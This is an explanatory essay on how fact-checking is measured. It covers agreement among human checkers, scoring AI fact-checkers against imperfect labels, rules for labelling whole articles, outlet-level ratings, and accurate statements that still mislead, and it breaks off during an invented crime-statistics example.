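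Fact-checkers also read each other's work. On 9 April 2021, Snopes rated as "Unproven" a claim that the rapper DMX had a Covid-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact cited the Snopes article and rated the claim "False". The verdicts differed here, but a checker who has read another's verdict may be more likely to repeat it, and agreement of that kind is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

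### Agreement by chance

Raw agreement depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose two raters judge 100 claims, and each calls 90 of them true:

| | Rater B: true | Rater B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: true** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Rater A: false** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose two fact-checkers label the same 100 claims, each calling 90 true and 10 false, and they agree on 90 claims. If they had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on 82 claims on average, 81 that both called true (0.9 × 0.9) and one that both called false (0.1 × 0.1).

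Cohen's kappa is the raters' agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*A* − *C*) ÷ (1 − *C*). Here that is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If each rater had called half of the claims true, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent, and the same 90 per cent observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

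The table shows why the correction matters to anyone using these raters to find misinformation. Rater B accepts five of the ten claims that rater A calls false.

Fleiss's kappa also corrects for chance agreement, but for a fixed number of raters above two, and Krippendorff's alpha can handle missing labels as well. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised relying on data that reach 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. Two members of Markowitz's team judged which PolitiFact statements were also in the *Post*'s database. They agreed on 92.8 per cent of the statements, with an alpha of 0.80. The MALINT annotators' 85 per cent agreement on credibility corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.67.

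### Individual checkers

Fact-checking organisations publish a verdict after several editors have discussed it, which removes disagreement that can be measured when individuals work alone. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), three professional fact-checkers rated the same news articles. All three chose the same category for 49 per cent of the articles, exactly two agreed for 42 per cent, and all three chose differently for 9 per cent. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.38.

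Those figures mean that a typical pair of checkers agreed on about 63 per cent of the articles. A model that always gave the most popular of the three verdicts would match a given checker 100 per cent of the time on the unanimous articles, two-thirds of the time where the vote was two to one, and a third of the time where all three differed. That averages 80 per cent, and no set of labels could do better. A model that agrees with checkers "as often as they agree with each other" could therefore still improve by about 17 percentage points.

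In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) did not find more agreement on single claims than on whole articles, even though a claim is smaller. The team, from Forum AI (an evaluation firm), Stanford and the University of Washington, built a benchmark of 3,135 prompts about politics and current events to test AI systems' answers. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals wrote standards for an answer's sources, factual accuracy and neutrality. Specialists then applied the standards to samples, and a senior expert settled disagreements.

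For the factual accuracy check, a model first split each answer into claims and kept only those that made sense alone, were specific enough to check, contained one assertion and stayed faithful to the answer. Specialists with fact-checking experience then labelled the claims. They saw the original question, the whole answer and its date, and they looked for outside evidence. They called a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it. Otherwise they called it true, even where the matter was ambiguous.

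The two experts' alpha on about 300 test claims was 0.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.51). If each expert called about a fifth of the claims false, as the make-up of the test set suggests, their raw agreement was about 80 per cent, but each accepted about half of the claims that the other rejected.

Wilde and colleagues concluded from the experts' written reasons that most of the disagreement was over how strictly to apply the standard, and little was over the facts. For example, one claim said that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could read the same speeches and votes and still disagree about whether "most" was accurate.

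The same kind of experts agreed more on questions that sound more subjective. Alpha was 0.83 for sorting sources into six types, such as scholarly or journalistic, and 0.72 for judging whether an answer was politically neutral. This must be partly because the neutrality standard is a flowchart with named rules and examples, while the factual standard leaves each expert to decide when a contradiction is "clear".

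Wilde and colleagues then built an AI judge from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 that could search the web. Its macro F1 against the settled expert labels was 0.69. It was better at confirming claims than at rejecting them. Calculating back from the published averages suggests that it rejected a little over a quarter of the claims the experts accepted, and that only about half of its "false" verdicts matched theirs.

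It can't be that harsh on ordinary claims, though, because when the team ran it on answers from four leading models, it marked between 0.85 and 4.3 per cent of their claims false. The test claims were presumably much harder than average, so 0.39 probably understates how well experts would agree on a typical claim.

### Grok, Perplexity and the checkers

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied how the chatbots Grok and Perplexity replied to X users who asked whether a post was true. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, compared the replies on 100 posts with the ratings of human fact-checkers. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 per cent of the time, significantly more often than they agreed with Grok (54.5 per cent) or Perplexity (57.7 per cent).

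The gap for Grok nearly vanished in later figures from the same study. *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that when three professionals rated 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time. The later numbers are the better guide because, with only 100 posts, chance alone can move percentages like these by five points or more. They are still not corrected for chance agreement, and they concern a model from early 2025.

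Grok agreed with the checkers about as often as they agreed with one another, with a gap of 1.4 points, but it may have made different kinds of mistakes. Two checkers may disagree over whether an exaggerated figure makes a post misleading, while a chatbot may disagree with both because it looked up the wrong election.

The two chatbots agreed with each other on 52.6 per cent of the posts that both rated, and on 13.6 per cent one of them said true and the other false. Wack and Warren found much higher agreement on more recent posts, from January and February 2026. They asked a Perplexity model to judge posts that Grok had already rated, and it agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones, excluding posts it couldn't resolve. Where Grok's verdict was mixed, the Perplexity model could resolve 167 posts and rated 100 of them accurate, so models, like people,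 seem to agree more on clearly true or false claims than on mixed ones.

### Scoring a model against imperfect labels

If human verdicts are sometimes wrong, a model's measured accuracy differs from its real accuracy. The difference is easy to calculate in a simple case with two labels, where the model is right with probability *p*, the gold label is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent.

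The model's label matches the gold label in two situations. Both may be right, which happens with probability *pq*. Or both may be wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and since there are only two labels, two wrong answers are the same answer. So

measured accuracy = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

For a model that is right 95 per cent of the time and gold labels that are right 85 per cent of the time, this gives an expected agreement of 0.8075 + 0.0075, or 81.5 per cent. The table shows other combinations.

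| Model's real accuracy | Gold labels 95% right | Gold labels 85% right | Gold labels 75% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.0% | 71.0% | 65.0% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 75.0% |

A perfect model scores only as high as the gold labels are accurate. Errors in the labels also shrink the measured gaps between models. If there are two possible labels and 85 per cent of the gold labels are correct, a real gap of five points between two models shrinks to 3.5, and detecting it takes about twice as many test claims. With more than two possible labels, scores fall slightly further, because the model and the gold label can both be wrong without matching.

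The formula can also be used to calculate a model's real accuracy from its measured accuracy. The real accuracy is (measured accuracy − (1 − *q*)) / (2*q* − 1). A model that scores 78 per cent against labels that are 85 per cent accurate is then right about 90 per cent of the time. But this works only if the errors are independent, and they often aren't.

If the statistics office revises an unemployment figure and both the fact-checker and the model rely on the old table, they make the same mistake, and the test counts it as a success for the model. If every error of the 95 per cent model fell on a claim that the gold labels also had wrong, it would score 90 per cent instead of 81.5. If none did, it would score 80. A model that is right only 85 per cent of the time but reproduces every error in the gold labels would score 100 per cent, outscoring the more accurate model. The risk is greatest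 when models drafted the gold labels, or when the model being tested was trained on labels from the same annotators.

In a study by Wilde and colleagues, a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had labelled false and the experts had labelled true. In 60 per cent of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Counting these cases, about 85 per cent of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

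That review could only improve the judge's record. It covered only cases where the judge and the experts differed, so it could not find a false claim that both had accepted. Lee and colleagues' review of the differing ratings had the same limitation. Estimating shared errors requires rechecking a random sample of the agreements too.

### What raises agreement

Clearer written guidelines improve agreement in some tasks. When Wilde and colleagues revised their guidelines for classifying sources, alpha rose from 0.74 to 0.82, and experts who hadn't helped write them reached 0.83 on new citations. They also had written guidelines for factual claims, but alpha there was only 0.39. Guidelines probably help most when they replace a judgement of degree with something a rater can look up, such as whether a source is a peer-reviewed paper, and nobody has a rule like that for how many countries count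 as "most".

Discussion also helps fact-checkers agree, but the agreement rate from before the discussion is the one that predicts how a new checker would label a new claim. Having a senior expert settle disputes gives every claim a single gold label but does not make independent raters agree more often. Lee and colleagues discussed the causes of the 228 rating differences until everyone agreed, but they do not report how often they agreed beforehand.

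Merging ratings on a scale usually raises raw agreement, but the size of the increase depends on which ratings are merged. When Lee and colleagues merged True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False, agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact rose only from 70 to 74 per cent. Lim split each scale in the middle, so neighbouring ratings on either side of the split counted as opposites. Michelle Amazeen, a communications researcher, had found much higher consistency in fact-checks of television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns, but she treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same.

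Wack and Warren show how agreement rises when middle verdicts are left out. Two people read 100 of Grok's replies and noted whether its verdict was true, false, mixed or declined. They agreed on 84 per cent of the replies, and on 99 per cent of the 72 that both had marked true or false. The task was easy, since they only had to report what Grok had concluded, but nearly all their disagreement involved the "mixed" label, which the 99 per cent figure leaves out. A test that keeps only unanimous claims also gets cleaner gold labels and an easier set of claims, which is one reason why RealTiCheck scored better on the claims its professionals agreed about.

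### Voting or reporting the split

Most researchers choose a single label for each item by voting. For *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, six professional fact-checkers rated each news article within about a day of publication, and their most common answer became the verdict. Voting makes sense if the disagreements are mistakes. Two checkers who are each right 89 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would agree on about 80 per cent of claims, and the majority of three such checkers would be right about 96 per cent of the time.

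Taking a majority vote makes less sense if the checkers differ over where to draw the line. The vote then reflects the most popular threshold among the people the researchers happened to hire, and another six might choose differently. An article that four of the six called false gets the same label as one that all six called false, and a model that expresses uncertainty about the first is marked down.

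Altuncu and colleagues object to simple majority voting for a different reason. It treats all fact-checkers as equally credible and thorough, and as free of political bias. They publish the verdicts on overlapping claims separately so that others can study the differences, and suggest giving each organisation a weight. Their trial weights increase with an organisation's experience, output and article length, among other things, and decrease with signs of political bias. They present these weights only as an illustration, and rewarding length is questionable because a long article isn't necessarily correct.

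Markowitz and colleagues would rather reduce the disagreement at its source, by having fact-checkers share definitions and rating systems that readers could compare across organisations. That might make PolitiFact's Half True comparable with the *Post*'s Pinocchios, but it would not settle whether an award for donating land counts as an award for environmental protection.

Someone deciding whether to attach a warning to a post needs one answer, so voting will remain in use. A test set doesn't need a single label for each claim, so researchers can publish every checker's label and score a model separately on the unanimous claims and the divided ones. They can also ask the checkers for reasons, as Wilde and colleagues did. A two-to-one vote alone would not have shown whether the third expert had misread the evidence or only had a stricter idea of "most".

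## Can a whole article be called true or false?

To call a whole article true or false, one needs a rule for combining the verdicts on its claims, and several reasonable rules give opposite answers about the same text. Take an invented news report, "Parliament approves higher minimum wage", which makes twelve claims:

1. Parliament approved a bill raising the minimum wage (the headline).
2. The vote was 61 to 48.
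3. It took place on Tuesday 3 March.
4. The bill raises the hourly minimum from $11 to $12.
5. The rise takes effect on 1 July.
6. About 200,000 workers earn the minimum.
7. The last rise was in 2022.
8. The labour minister, Ana Ruiz, introduced the bill.
9. Two members of her party voted against it.
10. The opposition leader, Tom Hale, told members that unemployment had doubled since the last rise.
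11. Food prices will go up by half a per cent next year because of the bill.
12. The bill now goes to the president for signature.

The report gets the day of the vote wrong, which was held on Wednesday 4 March. Hale did say what the report attributes to him, but he was wrong, because unemployment had risen only from 5.0 to 5.2 per cent. The claim about food prices is a forecast that nobody can check yet, and the rest of the report is right.

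One could call the report incorrect if any claim in it is false, or judge it by its central claim alone, which here is the headline. One could also require a certain share of its checkable claims, say 90 per cent, to be correct. Or one could weight errors by seriousness, giving one point for a slip, three for an error that misleads readers about something important and ten for a false central claim, and fail any article that reaches three points.

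For each rule, we must also decide whether to judge Hale's claim or only the report that Hale made it, because "Hale said that unemployment had doubled" is true but "unemployment had doubled" is false. The table gives the verdicts both ways and leaves the forecast out of the count.

| Rule | If the checker asks whether Hale said it | If the checker asks whether Hale was right |
|---|---|---|
| Any false claim fails the article | Incorrect (the date) | Incorrect (the date and Hale) |
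| The central claim decides | Correct | Correct |
| 90 per cent must be correct | Correct (10 of 11) | Incorrect (9 of 11) |
| Errors weighted by seriousness | Correct (1 point) | Incorrect (4 points) |

The eight verdicts split four to four, although nobody disputes the facts. Counting the forecast as a failed claim would change one more verdict, because only 10 of the 12 claims, or 83 per cent, would then pass.

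Every rule for labelling a whole article gives poor results in some cases. If any error makes an article false, a good report that gets a weekday wrong is labelled false. If only the central claim counts, the label ignores false statements elsewhere in the article. If the score is the share of statements that are accurate, a profile with nineteen accurate statements about a senator's career and one invented bribe scores 95 per cent. Weighting statements by importance handles the bribe and the weekday sensibly, but somebody has to set the weights, and the right weight depends on the story. Getting a date wrong by one day matters little in a report of a finished vote but a lot in a report that tells people when to vote.

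Fact-checkers use rules of this kind. Outside the United States, independent fact-checkers can rate posts on Meta's platforms as False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True (Meta, *How fact checking works*). Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* (updated in 2024) reserves False for content with no basis in fact. Partly False covers accounts of real events that get numbers or dates wrong, and content that mixes true and false "key claims" when the false ones don't predominate. The minimum wage report would presumably get Partly False for its date. The rating depends on both the number of false claims and how serious the errors are, and the fact-checker decides which claims are key.

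A dataset with only two labels has no suitable label for an article that is partly accurate. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) adds a "mixed" label for articles that combine accurate information with inaccurate or unverifiable information. This is more accurate, but few long articles are free of errors and unverifiable claims, so "mixed" could end up covering most of the news. *FakeWatch* (Raza, Khan and colleagues, 2024) labels about 9,500 election articles as real or fake, based on the source's record, the quality of the language, the checked facts, consistency with known events and editorial bias. It gives no formula for combining these five criteria, so a reviewer could label an accurate but badly spelled and slanted article either way.

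*CoVer* (2026) uses the term "aggregation-level conflict" for cases where a program splits a complex claim into parts and the parts get opposing verdicts. Its example is a correct attribution alongside a false statement about causes, which is close to the Hale problem.

### Splitting an article into claims

A program that judges an article claim by claim has to find the claims first. Wilde and colleagues set four conditions for these. A claim must stand alone, which "It takes effect on 1 July" doesn't, because a search engine can't identify what "it" refers to. A claim must also be specific enough to check, which rules out "Many people will benefit". It must make only one assertion, so the program has to divide "The bill, which Ruiz introduced, raises the minimum to $12". Finally, it must be faithful to the text, so the program can't shorten claim 10 to "unemployment doubled", which would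 attribute Hale's error to the reporter.

These requirements can conflict. To make claim 4 stand alone, a program might write "The bill that Parliament approved on 3 March raises the hourly minimum from $11 to $12". The added date is wrong, so a strict checker would reject a correct statement about pay. One error in the article could spread to every claim the program clarified with it.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, built a claim extractor called Claimify at Microsoft Research. It processes one sentence at a time, along with the sentences around it. A language model removes anything unverifiable, then looks for ambiguity. If readers would probably disagree about what the sentence means, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any part that was clear. Otherwise it splits the sentence into claims and marks any context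 it has inferred.

In a comparison of claim extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, 99 per cent of Claimify's claims followed from the source text, but they captured only about 88 per cent of the verifiable details. VeriScore's claims were just as faithful to the source but captured 56 per cent of those details. An article can therefore pass a check because the extractor missed a false detail.

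Extractors also differ over how many claims a text contains. In the test of faithfulness, 7,420 claims came from VeriScore and 27,717 from another extractor, DnD. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" makes two claims, but it could be divided further, down to "California exists". This is a problem for any rule that counts claims, because the result depends on how the text is split. If a program keeps "Tuesday 3 March" whole, the minimum wage report has one wrong claim out of eleven. If it separates the weekday from the date, the report has two wrong out of twelve, and its score falls from 91 to 83 per cent although the text is the same.

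Taking a claim out of context can reverse the verdict on it. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which the host's free-market views clash with John Smith's support for government regulations. An extractor might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checking system could then find that Smith opposes regulation of health care and reject the claim, although the original sentence was accurate.

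To measure how often this happens, they had GPT-4o rewrite each extracted claim with as much context as possible. A program then searched for evidence on the short and full versions separately and checked whether it supported each. In 11.5 to 13.5 per cent of cases, depending on the extractor and the search engine, only one version had support. In another 7 to 10 per cent, both had support, but the evidence found for the short version didn't support the full one. For example, a search for "Miller has been described as an architect" might return evidence about a man who designs buildings, when the original sentence was about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies.

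Missing context probably doesn't explain all of those reversals, because models sometimes change their verdicts for no visible reason. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model the same 293 claims and evidence twice, with the randomness setting at zero, and 20 verdicts (7 per cent) changed. The models and tasks differ too much to subtract that 7 per cent from the earlier reversal rate. The loss from missing context could well be larger for news reports than for chatbot answers, because news reports carry more of their meaning in quotations and earlier paragraphs.

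### The arithmetic of length

A longer article has more chances to contain an error. If each claim is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, an article with *n* claims contains at least one false claim with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Wilde and colleagues' May 2026 results for four chatbots show the effect in real text. Each model answered the same prompts with web search available. The last column is the formula's prediction for an answer of average length.

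| Model | Claims that were false | Claims per answer | Answers with a false claim | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.30% | 17.0 | 41.1% | 53% |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.62% | 19.0 | 42.9% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.07% | 11.5 | 24.6% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85% | 13.9 | 8.9% | 11% |

A model can be right about nearly 96 per cent of its claims and still put a falsehood in two answers out of five. The observed figures are lower than the predicted ones, probably because false claims cluster in some answers and because answers vary in length. The ranking of Claude and Grok also depends on the rule used. Claude had a higher share of false claims, but more of Grok's answers contained one, partly because Grok's answers were longer. A newspaper that publishes long investigations would likewise look worse than one that publishes short bulletins with the same error rate.

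The AI judge that counted these false claims tended to reject true ones, and a longer article gives both the writer and the checker more chances to make mistakes. The table shows how often wholly accurate articles would fail if a checker wrongly rejected 3 per cent of true claims and a single rejected claim failed the whole article.

| Claims in the article | Checker rejects 1% of true claims | Rejects 3% | Rejects 10% |
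|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% | 88% |
| 40 | 33% | 70% | 99% |

If one rejected claim is enough to fail an article, a checker that correctly labels 97 per cent of true claims would fail nearly half of all accurate twenty-claim articles. To keep that share below 5 per cent, it could wrongly reject only about one true claim in 390.

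Suppose a checker catches 90 per cent of false claims, wrongly flags 3 per cent of true ones, and flags an article if it flags any claim in it. Suppose also that it checks 1,000 articles of twenty claims each, and that 100 of them contain one false claim. If its errors are independent, it would flag about 94 of those 100 articles, some of them only because it misjudged a true claim, along with about 410 of the 900 accurate ones. Fewer than one flagged article in five would contain a false claim.

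Failing an article only when the checker rejects at least two claims cuts the false alarm rate from 46 to 12 per cent. But the checker would then flag only about 41 per cent of articles with a single false claim, which is the kind a careful deceiver would write. It would be better to show an editor which claims the checker rejected. She can look up one date in a minute, but she can't tell from the label "factually incorrect" on an 800-word article which claims to check.

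These calculations assume that a checker's errors are independent, but often they aren't. If the checker can't find sources for a story about a small town, it may reject ten true claims in that one article. Errors like these would concentrate false alarms in fewer articles, and on stories that few other outlets cover.

### Quotations, opinion, satire and old news

Some articles are hard to label true or false, even when they make few claims and the checker is perfect, because people don't agree on what the label would mean.

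Reported speech is the most common case in political news. When a claim contains a phrase such as "said", "announced" or "according to", the fact-checker that Pavlíček and colleagues tested runs a second check, which requires the cited passages to establish who spoke, what they said and when. This check tests whether Hale made his remark but not whether unemployment doubled. Together with three other safeguards, it lowered accuracy by six points, to 65 per cent, on 100 real-world claims, because the safeguards replaced too many correct verdicts with "not enough information".

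The truth of the quoted statement should arguably count towards the article's label. Many readers of the minimum wage report will come away believing that unemployment doubled, and the reporter could have added the real figure. Meta takes roughly this view, and its definition of Missing Context includes reporting somebody else's false claim without questioning it. But voters need to know what Hale says, and a system that marked accurate quotations as false would penalise newspapers for covering politicians who lie. It would also penalise fact-checkers, who have to quote a claim to debunk it. Meta's rules also leave it unclear what a fact-checker should do with a news report that passes on a politician's falsehood, because politicians' speech isn't eligible for fact-checking, according to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*.

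Opinion is hard for a different reason, because a checker cannot verify a sentence like "The rise is a disaster for small shops." A column made up entirely of such sentences contains no false claims, but its share of correct claims is undefined because it has no claims to check. Meta exempts opinion unless it rests on false information. Its example of a Partly False post argues for a policy change using several key claims, one of which is provably false. With forecasts, a checker cannot yet confirm that food prices will go up by half a per cent next year, but can confirm today that the central bank expects them to.

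Satire is false on purpose, and its readers are meant to know it. Meta has a separate rating for satire that a reasonable user wouldn't immediately recognize as satire. *FakeWatch* lists satire and parody among the forms of fake news. Under a two-way label, a satirical article and a fabricated bank document are both "factually incorrect". That is accurate but not very helpful, because the label doesn't distinguish satire from an attempt to deceive.

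Finally, an article can become wrong even if nobody edits it. Suppose the president vetoes the minimum wage bill on 10 March. The statement that the rise takes effect on 1 July was a fair account of the bill as passed, but a program searching the web in April would find the veto and reject the statement. Like PolitiFact, Wilde and colleagues had their experts judge each statement by the information available at the time. That is the right way to judge a writer, but someone reading the old article in April needs to know about the veto. Meta's rating guidelines cover one version of this problem by letting fact-checkers rate a post False for presenting a genuine but old government order as current when a newer one contradicts it. That rating depends on how someone presented the order, which an archive of article texts does not record.

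### Giving every article its outlet's rating

Because individual articles are so hard to label, many researchers skip them and give each article the rating of the outlet that published it.

The NELA-GT datasets are the best-known example of labelling articles by their outlet. For *NELA-GT-2018*, Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019) collected 713,534 articles from 194 outlets and attached outlet ratings from eight organisations, though 40 of the outlets had no rating from any of them. They argued that experts are too slow to check thousands of articles, and that the news has moved on by the time they finish. An outlet's rating applies to a new article as soon as it is published. Nørregaard and colleagues also noted that propaganda can mislead without a fabricated claim, so fact-checks of individual statements would miss some of it.

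Rating outlets takes far less work than rating each article. *NELA-GT-2022* (Gruppi, Horne and Adali, 2022) contains 1,778,361 articles from 361 outlets, 337 of which had a rating from one organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check. Reading every article once, at 58 seconds each, would take one person nearly 14 years of full-time work. Outlet ratings are also available when there is still little information about a new claim, and *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) recommends using them then.

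NewsGuard's score from 0 to 100 is based on nine criteria, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* (2024), a study of web searches. The criteria include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors, and separates news from opinion. A score below 60 counts as unreliable. Because the score doesn't measure the share of a site's articles that are false, an outlet could fall below 60 even if most of its articles are accurate.

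Labelling articles by their outlet's rating can cause errors in both directions, and the collection that Eldifrawi and colleagues assembled contains examples of each. Media Bias/Fact Check rates CBS Sports "high" for factual reporting. Of the eighteen CBS Sports articles in the collection, the team's system classified sixteen as factual, one as mixed and one as misleading, so the outlet's rating would probably mislabel two. The same organisation gives Fox News a low credibility rating, but the only Fox article in the collection was neutral and factual, so labelling by outlet would have marked it unreliable. The team's system instead infers an outlet's rating from its articles, and from that one article it rated Fox highly credible. It made no such mistakes for outlets with eight or more articles. The article verdicts came from a language model with a web search, so they may also contain errors.

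### Do the outlet ratings agree?

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six lists that together rated 11,520 websites. The correlations between pairs of lists ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. Lin and colleagues interpreted this as substantial agreement about the sites' relative quality, which is fair for most pairs. They combined the lists into a single scale, estimating missing ratings statistically. On this scale, Reuters scores 1.00 and Natural News 0.00.

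Raters who rank sites in a similar order can still disagree on a two-way label, because it needs a cut-off. NewsGuard's cut-off of 60 puts 80 per cent of the sites on a list by professional fact-checkers in the low category, but only 29 per cent of those on a list by Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates news sources. Part of the gap is because the lists cover different sites, and the fact-checkers' list has only 60, most of them poor. But the label can also differ for the same outlet. On a scale from 0 to 1, Fox News gets similar scores from NewsGuard (0.57), Media Bias/Fact Check (0.58) and Ad Fontes (0.61), yet a researcher with a cut-off of 0.60 would label every Fox article unreliable using either of the first two lists and reliable using Ad Fontes.

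Other disagreements are about the outlet itself. The left-wing site Common Dreams gets 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge a larger limitation, which is that rating a whole site assumes everything on it is of the same quality. This is "rarely (and perhaps never)" true, and poor sites often republish accurate copy from agencies such as the Associated Press.

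Asking a language model for the ratings doesn't solve these problems. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, updated 2025), Yang and Menczer gave nine models from 2024 the addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility score between 0 and 1 for each. The models' scores correlated at 0.79 with one another on average, but at only 0.50 with human experts' ratings. A majority vote among the models would probably not have brought the ratings much closer to the experts'.

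The larger models often declined to rate obscure sites, and only 41 per cent of the sites got a score from all nine models. Smaller models tended to answer anyway and made more outright errors. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Newer models haven't obviously solved the problem. When Eldifrawi and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 up to five articles from each outlet and took a majority vote, it sorted 59 per cent of the outlets correctly into three credibility classes, compared with about a third for guessing.

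### What a detector learns from outlet labels

Outlet labels are most harmful when researchers train a detector on them, because the detector can learn to recognise publishers. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection in which all 21,417 "real" articles come from Reuters and all 23,481 "fake" ones come from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. The word "Reuters" appears in 99.2 per cent of the real articles. A classifier given only each article's subject category achieved a perfect F1 score, because the two groups use different category names.

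Verma removed the categories, the agency's name and duplicate articles, and a simple word-based classifier still reached an F1 of 0.98. Deleting the 1,000 most predictive words lowered the F1 only to 0.93, so house style seems to run through the whole text. He then tested the trained classifiers on LIAR, a collection of short claims rated by PolitiFact, and their ability to rank false claims above true ones was close to chance. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because short claims differ from articles in more than their labels. Even so, a 99 per cent score on the original collection is not evidence that a classifier can detect falsehood.

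There is some evidence that publisher recognition is not the whole explanation. *Yesterday's News* (2024) reports that the same kind of model, trained to name each article's publisher, scored an average of only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was far below the models' scores for detecting misinformation. But a detector can score well without identifying which of several hundred sites published an article. It only has to distinguish sites with a copy desk from sites without one, which is much easier and doesn't require checking facts.

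To avoid the weakness of outlet labels, *FakeWatch* used GPT-4 and human reviewers to relabel 5,000 NELA-GT articles. But its reviewers had instructions to look harder at articles from sources with a history of inaccuracy. Although that makes sense in fact-checking, in a dataset it lets the outlet's reputation influence the labels again.

Outlet ratings work better when the question is about large numbers of articles. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (2025) scored posts on seven social media platforms by the quality of the news sites they linked to. Some links to low-quality sites lead to accurate articles, but this matters little for comparing platforms if the proportion is similar on each. It might not be, since the stories people share from a site may be much less accurate on one platform than on another.

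## What does a "factually correct" label miss?

A text can leave readers with a false belief even if every statement in it is true, and a "factually correct" label doesn't show this. Readers infer more than a text states, so someone who can predict their inferences can mislead them using only true statements.

Stricter fact-checking doesn't catch claims that mislead without being false. *SoK* (2026) surveys formal methods for fact-checking, in which software proves that a conclusion follows from its premises. One such system, VeriFin, checks financial claims against filed data. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims in a test where other systems accepted between 6 and 92. But the survey also cites Chan and colleagues' observation that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than its premises support.

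Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines a message's misleadingness as the distance between the conclusion it encourages and the one the evidence supports, whether or not its individual statements are true.

### How accurate statements mislead

The most familiar way to mislead with accurate facts is to leave something out. Yi's main example is a post comparing poverty under Donald Trump and Joe Biden, which D'Angelo Gore analysed for FactCheck.org in 2023. The post accurately reported changes in the Supplemental Poverty Measure, a US statistic that counts many government benefits as income. It encouraged readers to conclude that Trump's policies had reduced poverty and Biden's had raised it, but it largely left out the pandemic. Temporary relief programmes had lowered measured poverty, which rose again when they ended.

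A speaker can also choose a convenient baseline. In August 2023 Jim Justice, then governor of West Virginia, criticised Biden's economic policies in a post saying that credit card debt was above $1 trillion for the first time. The figure was right, but total debt in dollars tends to set records whenever prices and the population are growing, so a record is weak evidence of whether families are struggling. Debt as a share of income would be a better measure.

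Headlines can mislead even when the article underneath is careful, because many people never open it. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that more than three-quarters of the links people share on social media are shared without clicking on them. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2025) discusses a *Washington Post* headline from November 2022, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths", which the *Post* later changed. The headline was true, and it described what one would expect if the vaccines worked and most people had taken them. Suppose 900,000 people in a city of a million are vaccinated, and the vaccine cuts the risk of death from 50 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000. Then 90 vaccinated and 50 unvaccinated people die. The vaccinated make up 64 per cent of the deaths, although their risk of dying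 was a fifth of that of the unvaccinated.

People can use an accurate article with an accurate headline to support a false claim. In 2012 *The New York Times* published "As More Vote by Mail, Faulty Ballots Could Impact Elections". Goel and colleagues found that Twitter users shared it in 2020 to support the false claim that widespread fraud would decide, or had decided, that year's election. Others shared an accurate local report that a West Virginia mail carrier had pleaded guilty to attempted election fraud. No label on either article could have caught this, because the false claim was the conclusion people drew from the articles.

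### One set of figures, two accurate claims

Suppose a governor took office in January 2020 and signed a tougher sentencing law at the end of 2022. The state's murder figures (invented here) are as follows:

| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murders | 410 | 500 | 600 | 640 | 610 | 570 | 540 |

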